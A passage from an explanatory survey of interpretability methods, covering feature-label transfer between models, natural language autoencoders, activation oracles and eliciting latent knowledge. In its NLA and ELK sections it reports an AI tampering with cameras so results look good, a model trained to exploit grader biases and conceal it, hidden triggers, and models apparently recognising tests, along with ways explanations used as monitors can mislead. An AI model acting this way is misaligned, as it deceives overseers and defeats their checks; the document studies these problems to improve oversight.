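Puri and colleagues first tested whether the translation preserved what activates a feature. For each of 100 randomly chosen atlas features, they ranked new sentences by how strongly the feature responded in Gemma, then by how well each sentence matched the translated feature in another model. They measured the agreement with average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences that activate the feature come at the top. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 over eight models, including GPT-2 and three sizes of Qwen, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The translation therefore preserves much of what activates a feature but misplaces many sentences.

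A retrieval test gave much better results. GPT-4o mini wrote 20 sentences for each of 454 Llama neurons that already had labels. Puri and colleagues ran the sentences through Gemma, turned the average activations into a query, and checked how high the correct neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.97.

This was an easy test. Puri and colleagues had kept only neurons with reliable labels, and only if the sentences activated the intended neuron most strongly. Their figure for random guessing, 0.015, is what we would expect from ranking 454 candidates, which suggests that they ranked each neuron only against the others they had kept. More importantly, the queries came from example sentences, so the test didn't involve the atlas's labels. It shows that the map can find a neuron with a clear meaning,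 but not that the atlas would have labeled it correctly.

For steering, Puri and colleagues compared translated vectors with ones built directly in Llama. Both kinds were made using example sentences for ten concepts. A language model judged whether the resulting texts expressed the concept. A score of 0 means steering never helped, and 100 means every text expressed the concept at the best steering strength.

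| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Built in Llama | Translated from the atlas | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

The translated vectors scored only 5.6 points lower on average. Queries built from labelled features alone, without example sentences, also scored above 30 in layer 30.

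The choice of map matters a great deal. Ordinary linear regression had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.85 in the retrieval test with 10,000 sentences, but only 0.03 with all 500,000. Puri and colleagues also point out that the method assumes the two models learn comparable concepts, and that the sentences must be varied enough to activate every feature in the atlas.

### Moving features between language models

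Other researchers transfer the components themselves. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and trained the two maps to undo each other. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger one, they translate an activation down, apply the SAE, and translate the result back up. (Some researchers instead train one dictionary on several models at once.)

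When Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B version, the SAEs left 21 to 42 per cent of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so its SAE can't detect anything the larger model represents outside the corresponding subspace. Transferred SAEs are still a useful starting point for training. In the Pythia family, they reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE for the larger model by 30 to 50 per cent.

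How consistently a feature transferred depended on its kind. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic if it was not. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. This is a problem for carrying labels from one network to another, because most of the concepts people want to find in a network are semantic.

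Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they transferred steering vectors between the two Gemma models. The vectors, which make a model answer in a particular language, worked almost as well as the receiving model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

Several other studies have steered one model with vectors from another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding vectors in a small model and mapping them into a large one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the vectors that two models store for their output tokens. With this map, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 had mostly similar effects on the 8B version.

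SAEs and steering vectors sometimes transfer between closely related models without a map. *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that an SAE trained on a base model usually works on its chat version too. An exception was the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed more than usual. Steering vectors transfer less reliably. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors from an instruction-tuned sibling gave one base model 38 per cent of the improvement it got from its own vectors, and vectors from a sibling trained on mathematics gave it 32 per cent.

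### Steering transfers better than explanation

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested steering and explanation on the same family of models. The steering vector came from Qwen3-1.7B and discouraged the model from rechecking its reasoning. Vitenko mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and tuned its strength for each. It shortened their answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30 to 35 per cent, whereas random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer. (On hard competition problems, accuracy fell by three to seven percentage points across the four models.)

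Vitenko also used a natural language autoencoder, trained on the small model, to turn activations into English and back. The rebuilt activations accounted for 63 per cent of the variance when the originals came from the small model, and 33 and 39 per cent when they were mapped in from two of the larger models. Most of the loss came from converting the activations to English and back, because the maps alone preserved 58 and 69 per cent.

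The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko looked at points where the small model and a larger one had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting their answer. This difference correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with the difference in how much doubt appeared in their descriptions, so the descriptions were mostly about the text both models had read. A borrowed explanation could therefore be accurate about a passage but miss what the new model was about to do differently.

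### Errors that come with the labels

A copied label can be wrong because it was already wrong in the original network. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that automatic labels can be too broad, fit many features equally well, or leave out what a feature does to the output. One feature it examines was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activated it most strongly was always "forever".

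Meng and colleagues' own method trains a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. They warn that the model may repeat errors in the existing labels it learns from. It doesn't always do so, and for the feature above it produced the label "forever". A model trained on thousands of labels may be able to avoid some individual mistakes, whereas Atlas-Alignment copies each label unchanged.

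Meng and colleagues also used an affine map to let an explainer based on Gemma 3 27B label features from two smaller Gemma models. For the 1B model, its labels matched the existing ones in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the test set, slightly more often than those of an explainer trained on the 1B model itself. For the 4B model, they matched in 32 to 49 per cent of cases, compared with 38 to 56 per cent for an explainer trained on the 4B model. Using a larger model's explainer may therefore help most when the smaller model is too small to serve as a good explainer of its own features. But a match with the existing label doesn't show that either label is correct.

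A label can also be correct in the original network and wrong in the new one. The 2026 post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* mapped 45 features from Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma 3 27B and used Gemma's natural language autoencoder to describe them. Each description was generally closer to the one Qwen's own autoencoder gave for the same feature than to those it gave for other features. But Gemma's autoencoder described a feature labeled "food and recipes" as being about preparing mushrooms. This error could be spotted only because the Qwen feature already had a label, which features in an unexplained network would not have.

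Chen and colleagues found a subtler change in a feature that, in the small version of GPT-2, turns off an attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens. After transfer to the medium version, the feature still turned one head off but also turned another on, so the original label would describe only one of its two effects.

Using a single atlas for many models also makes its mistakes harder to notice. If the atlas has the wrong label for a feature, every model we align with it may get the same label. The matching labels would then seem to be independent evidence, although they all came from the atlas.

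### When the right label is missing

Even a perfect atlas can only return labels that it contains. Suppose a network has a feature for conceding defeat, which is active when a chess player resigns and when a candidate concedes an election. The atlas has a feature for chess but none for conceding. After translation, the new feature's direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the chess direction c, and at most 0.02 with any other labelled direction. We can write

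v = 0.6c + 0.8r,

where r is perpendicular to c and all three vectors have length 1. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.36 and 0.64, so 64 per cent of the feature's squared length lies outside the chess direction. A method that returns the nearest label will still answer "chess", since no other label comes close. If the atlas directions are perpendicular, the other 64 per cent could be spread over 1,600 of them at 0.02 each, and none of these would stand out in a list of matches.

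Comparing the result with random directions wouldn't reveal that the label leaves out most of what the feature represents. In a space of 16,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.008, so 0.6 is overwhelming evidence of a real connection with chess.

Orthogonal Procrustes can completely hide the fact that something is missing from the atlas. Its constraint TTᵀ = I gives every row of T a length of 1, so T describes every neuron entirely in terms of atlas features, even when the atlas lacks what the neuron represents. One check is to predict the neuron's activations on new text from the atlas features and withhold the label if the prediction is poor.

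We could also test the label in the new network, using near misses. A chess feature would be active on a discussion of chess openings and inactive on a concession speech, but this feature would do the opposite. We could confirm the error by turning the feature up in a story about an election, which should make a candidate concede rather than start a game of chess. To find out how often such errors occur, we could delete the chess feature from the atlas, translate a neuron that we know represents chess, and see which label it gets and how high the score is. Repeating this for many concepts would show whether a low score is a reliable sign that a label is missing.

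Most of these checks require work on the new network, which the atlas was supposed to save. Defenders can reply that labels need checking however we obtain them, and that the atlas still saves researchers from training and labelling a new SAE. For many purposes, a partly correct label is also good enough. Someone looking for neurons related to deception needs a short list of candidates to examine, and someone who wants to steer a model can judge a direction by its effects. A larger atlas would also have fewer gaps, and researchers could add features for the concepts they care about most.

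These replies work best when we know what we are looking for. If a new network has developed a concept that the labelled one lacks, the atlas has no feature for us to put in the query. We could find which neuron to examine by noticing that the atlas features predict it poorly, but we would have to work out what it represents from the new network itself.

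## The view that activations should be translated straight into English

Ordinary English can express much more than an atlas of labels. Even if no atlas had an entry for conceding defeat, anyone who understood the feature could write "someone accepts that they have lost". If a language model could read an activation and describe its content this way, researchers wouldn't need to choose a basis, find the components and label each one.

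Training a model to translate activations into English is hard because nobody knows exactly what an activation represents, so nobody can mark a description of it right or wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) address this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They use one language model to describe the activation in English and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They judge the description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. They call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

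### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both models start as copies of the target, the language model that researchers want to understand. A round trip has three steps:

1. Take the target's activation h at one layer and one token, and scale it to length 1. For the main Claude experiments, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give the verbalizer (AV) a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h inserted where the embedding of one word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
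3. Give z to the reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. An affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

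variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the variance explained would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An unmodified copy of the target makes a poor verbalizer because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start on written examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read each shortened passage and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brought the variance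 explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The remaining training uses reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

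The loss doesn't require the explanations to be in English, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the variance explained went up. Training therefore also includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the warm start and this penalty are what keep the text readable. The reconstruction error would be just as low if the two models used a code of their own.

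### What the explanations contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation between the two lines mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second line.

To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original). Then they added this direction to the model's activation at the end of the first line, with strength α:

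h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

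The two models could still be passing information through details of wording that a reader wouldn't notice. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained much more, as expected, since this removes content.

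But many statements in the explanations are false. The explanation for the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Reinforcement learning did not change how often such false claims appeared. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and treat them as hypotheses to check by other means.

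### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user towards a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the goal and the word. Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, such as questions about an instruction the target model has received, whereas NLAs are trained without such answers. A researcher can ask an oracle about one property directly, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question, the scores of their own oracles shifted by up to ten percentage points. They also found that simpler, cheaper pretraining often produced oracles as good as those built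 from NLAs.

Oracles are hard to evaluate because an activation contains much of the text that produced it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle could reconstruct this text and answer from it alone, without reporting anything about the target's own processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested how much this matters by giving a language model only the input text. The model did as well as or better than methods that read activations on a standard set of questions. The same doubt applies to an NLA, whose explanation could be just a sensible summary of the passage.

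### A perfect round trip with the wrong words

Suppose a user is asking about trademarks, and the verbalizer correctly writes this down. We then make the verbalizer swap the words "trademark" and "copyright" in its explanations, and make the reconstructor swap them back before reading. The reconstructor gets the same text as before, so it produces the same activation. But a person who reads the explanation will think the conversation is about copyright.

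Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this works for every consistent relabelling. Let σ be a rule that replaces each possible text with another, so that no two texts become the same and the change can always be undone. The relabelled verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the relabelled reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ first. For the whole round trip,

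(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

The new pair therefore has the same reconstruction score as the old one on every activation, by any measure that depends only on the round trip. This is the same argument as the one from changes of basis, with words in place of axes. But what a reader learns depends on σ, because reading the relabelled text in the ordinary way is equivalent to reading the original text with the wrong meanings attached to its words. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a reader will form true beliefs. Yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), this score is still the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

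A defender can reply that training favours ordinary meanings over relabellings. After the warm start, both models use "trademark" to mean trademark, and the penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away. Denamganaï accepts that, among the NLAs that training actually produces, those that reconstruct better might also be more readable. The paraphrase tests also make some private codes unlikely, though they couldn't detect every swap of meanings. If both models had come to use "copyright" for trademarks, a paraphrase would still contain "copyright", and the reconstructor would still interpret it as trademark.

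This reply makes the meaning of the explanations depend on the warm start, and so on Claude's guesses about what a model reading the passage would be thinking. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, changed these guesses, giving one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start consisting entirely of implausible statements. Reinforcement learning for better reconstruction did very little to correct this. Afterwards, the NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. The language model used to judge plausibility was evidently strict, since it rated only 7.6 per cent of the standard NLA's statements plausible. Even so, reinforcement learning had lowered that figure from 21 per cent, and had raised the figure for the NLA with the implausible start only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent.

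### Recognising a conversation and describing it correctly

Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn from the explanations written by two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma 3 12B. The experiment used 96 real conversations with chatbots for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each NLA explained a single activation from near the end of each conversation.

A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation's topic and style, and of what the user and the assistant did. It then edited each account to make two sets of up to eight false versions, changing one claim per version in the first set and two in the second. For example, it changed a story about "reality-shifting" to one about "time-traveling". Filters removed false versions that were clumsy or that a judge with the transcript might accept as true.

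Another language model, acting as the judge, read the NLA's explanation, compared the true account with one set of false ones, and picked the account that fitted the explanation best. Its score was the share of false accounts that ranked below the true one. A judge can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because all the false ones are edits of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the explanation of a different conversation, to obtain a baseline score s₀, and reported the gain over that baseline as a share of the largest gain possible:

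gain = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The table shows the results for Qwen. In half the tests, a paraphrase replaced the true account, so that the judge couldn't rely on wording that the true account shared with the false ones.

| What the judge read | True account | Score | Score with the wrong conversation's evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
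| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation | Original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| NLA explanation | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

The result for Gemma was better, but the judge still gained only about a quarter as much from the explanations as from the transcript. The judge did much better with the explanations on an easier task, in which the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. It scored 0.857 on this task with Qwen's explanations, when guessing would have scored about 0.5. A reader can therefore usually tell which conversation an explanation came from, but can hardly tell from it whether a particular claim about that conversation is true.

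The training objective is a likely reason. It rewards an explanation for bringing the reconstructor close to one activation, and doesn't require the explanation to rule out a false description that resembles the true one. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method, had already seen a sign of this. Denamganaï recounts that Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the round trip was working, which didn't mean that the descriptions were good.

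A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause. When Denamganaï compared the accounts using reconstructors instead of a language model, Gemma's reconstructor gained as much from Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own did, although it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. But on the original wording, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's did. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions that Qwen's reconstructor didn't learn, but neither NLA's explanations distinguished well between true and false accounts.

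Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation, or not in a form that is easy to read. A linear probe that predicted the transcript's overall meaning from Qwen's activation gained 17 per cent on the original wording but showed no significant gain on paraphrases. A single activation near the end of a long conversation is unlikely to record whether the user mentioned trademarks or copyright ten messages earlier. The results therefore partly reflect the limits of reading one activation at a time. The filters also somewhat exaggerate the gap between explanation and transcript, because they kept only false accounts that a judge could reject using the transcript.

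### Facts that are not in the transcript

Nobody needs an NLA to find out what a conversation is about, since they can read the conversation. Denamganaï makes this precise. Let Y be any fact that the transcript T settles. The target computes the activation h from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation Z from the activation, so information about Y can only be lost along the way:

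I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

Beyond what we can learn from the transcript, an NLA can only show us what the model does with the text, such as whether it is planning something or what its answer depends on. What the model does depends on its weights as well as the text, and the activation contains some information about both.

Denamganaï tested one fact of this kind: whether a hint caused a model's answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". In some cases, the hint changed the model's answer. In others, it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts of the two cases look alike, so the only way to distinguish them is to run the model separately without the hint.

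A linear probe could partly distinguish the cases from the activation just before the answer. Given one case of each kind, it would pick the right one 72 to 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the subject of the question and the fact that an answer was due. No method of reading the explanations gained more than 8 per cent. The information was in the activation but did not reach the text, at least at the one position Denamganaï examined.

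Other ways of turning activations into text did no better on this task. On the accounts of conversations, an activation oracle for Gemma gave the judge a gain of 19 per cent, somewhat less than the NLA did. The test was hard for the oracle because it received only the general request "Describe this text" and had to read a layer it hadn't been trained on. Asking it directly about the hint might have worked better.

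### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards the wrong property of a description. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second explains what the activation does. If we deleted the second clause, or wrote instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the description was true.

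Their other example comes from research on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". We could describe the intermediate state as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". Suppose both phrases led to the same reconstruction. Both identify Texas, but only the first describes how the model got from the question to the answer. An intervention can test that account. When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

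This distinction limits what we can conclude from one encouraging result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The reconstructor therefore seems able to detect falsehoods, if only weakly. But all the deleted claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

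They are less convincing when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to explanatory clauses, since they admit that such a clause can change the reconstruction. If a model's activations differ between softening bad news and merely reporting it, a correct statement about softening could help the reconstructor tell these cases apart. But a false statement associated with the same activations would help just as much.

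### The problem of the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a general form of this problem before language models could describe activations. Its example is an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, then chooses actions whose results look good on camera. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The system's internal state would include the fact that the cameras had been tampered with, but the footage wouldn't show it. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is a kind of translation.

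The obvious solution is to train a reporter, a model that reads the system's internal state and answers our questions, on cases where we know the right answers. In those cases, however, a reporter that told us what the system knows would give the same answers as one that worked out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training therefore doesn't favor either strategy. The answers differ only when the person would be wrong, which is when we most need the reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls the second kind of reporter a human simulator because it reasons within the human's model of the world rather than the AI's.

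Activation oracles face this problem directly because they learn from questions whose answers people already know. NLAs avoid part of it because nobody approves or rejects the text during reinforcement learning. The verbalizer is rewarded only for describing the activation fully enough to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer might therefore report honestly even when the target model would lie.

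But the verbalizer first learns to write from summaries by Claude, which was given only the text. If the target's activation recorded that a camera had been tampered with, and nothing in the text showed this, Claude's summary would leave it out. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer would have to learn that mentioning the tampering improved the reconstruction, and the reconstructor would have to learn what the mention meant. This could happen if tampering changed the activation a lot, but if it changed the activation only slightly, a sentence about the scene in front of the camera would probably get more reward.

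The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

### Checking explanations by other means

Defenders of NLAs can accept most of this, since they don't propose to rely on reconstruction alone. In several cases, an explanation led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to a hypothesis that they could confirm independently. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. In one conversation, they did so before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English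 but paired with untranslated answers.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how SAE features influence an output, confirmed this.

NLAs also helped in a test with a known solution. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of the models that grade AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors then tried to find the motive behind its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, against less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. However, this NLA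 began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its verbalizer may have drawn on what that model had learned about graders' biases as well as on the activations. The text would still help an auditor, but the auditors' success would be weaker evidence that the text describes a particular activation.

The evidence is harder to interpret when nobody knows the truth. Explanations of Opus 4.6's activations often suggest that the model suspects a test when it hasn't said so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16 per cent of conversations in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary use. The signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model away from the idea of a test, and more common when they steered it towards that idea.

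Šekrst and Geld agree that something in the model must track the difference between tests and ordinary use. They doubt that these results show a belief about being tested, because a state that registered artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would have responded the same way. They also point out that the advice to confirm explanations by other means is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and deception, which are the main reasons for building NLAs.

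Causal edits can answer some of these doubts. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation and steered the model with the difference, as they had for the rhyme. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made the model more likely to say that word. Here the edit changed only how the explanation described the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through the public version of the model.

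Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering might act like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The activation could then represent an instruction, a belief or a tendency to give a certain answer. They still recommend the same procedure as a routine check. We edit the clause that describes what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and we should mark it as unverified. If it does, we can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. This is essentially the intervention test for neuron labels, and an NLA makes it easy to run because the edit is in plain English.

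There is also evidence that the text follows the activations closely, at least for single words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen, and gave the results to NLAs for four open models. The explanations named the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizers couldn't simply have been summarising a source text. But naming the right word is a form of identification, so the result doesn't show whether NLAs can explain what a state does.

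### Newer tests and improvements

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing introduced tests that resemble real audits but have known answers. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B had to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. They asked each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen had but couldn't report directly.

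This is compatible with Denamganaï's proof that the explanation can't contain more information about the text than the text itself, because a weak reader may use a summary better than the original. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions. An NLA may therefore help most when no stronger model is available to read the same text.

Bazzani and Mossing also changed the method. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, a language-model judge rewards claims that are verifiably true and penalises those that are verifiably false. The new NLA beat the standard one on most tests, and a larger share of its checkable claims were true. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and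 full of hedges. The reward also applies only to claims that the judge can check against the text, so it can't directly correct a false account of what the model is planning.

None of these changes made the NLA better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï used probes to find such information in two other models on a similar task, although the explanations for those models left it out. This makes Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion less likely as a general explanation.

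Longer training did not always help either. All the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer replaced information useful to an auditor with details that improved reconstruction more. The relabelling proof shows that good reconstruction does not, in principle, guarantee explanations that are useful to a reader, and in these runs ordinary training improved reconstruction while making the explanations less useful in these two respects.

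Denamganaï proposes adding to the objective a reward for explanations that let a reader reject false accounts close to the true one. Someone would have to supply the true and false accounts. That is easy for the topic of a conversation, but for a model's plans or intentions we would first need another way to find out the truth. Researchers could create the internal state on purpose, for example by steering a model towards a certain attitude while leaving the transcript unchanged. They would then know what a correct explanation should mention, but would still have to show that an NLA trained on these artificial states also describes those that arise naturally.

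## What different networks share

Researchers disagree about how similar the arrangement of inputs is from one network to another. The distances between all pairs of inputs might match, or networks might match only in which inputs are close together. Most tests have compared networks with little in common, one trained on images and the other on text.

### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose we have 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each photograph, we use a vision model's activations to find the ten most similar photographs, and a language model's activations for the captions to find the ten most similar captions. If three of the ten items are the same, the score for that photograph is 0.3. The average over all the photographs is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or neighbour overlap for short:

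overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks. Huh and colleagues used this measure, with k = 10, as their main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They didn't know which layers of the two networks would correspond, so they tried every pair and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with language models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with one another. More detailed captions increased agreement between vision and language models, as we would expect if both were representing the same scenes.

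Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence. The more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations are good enough, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world where every observation reveals the complete state, certain networks learn the same similarities between inputs whether they are trained on images or text. The similarity of two observations is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance, plus a constant. This is a strong prediction because it specifies exact similarities as well as which inputs are neighbours.

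The evidence was weaker than the prediction. The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA might be too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

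### Agreement by chance

To calculate CKA, we put each network's activations into a matrix with one row per input, X for one network and Y for the other, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

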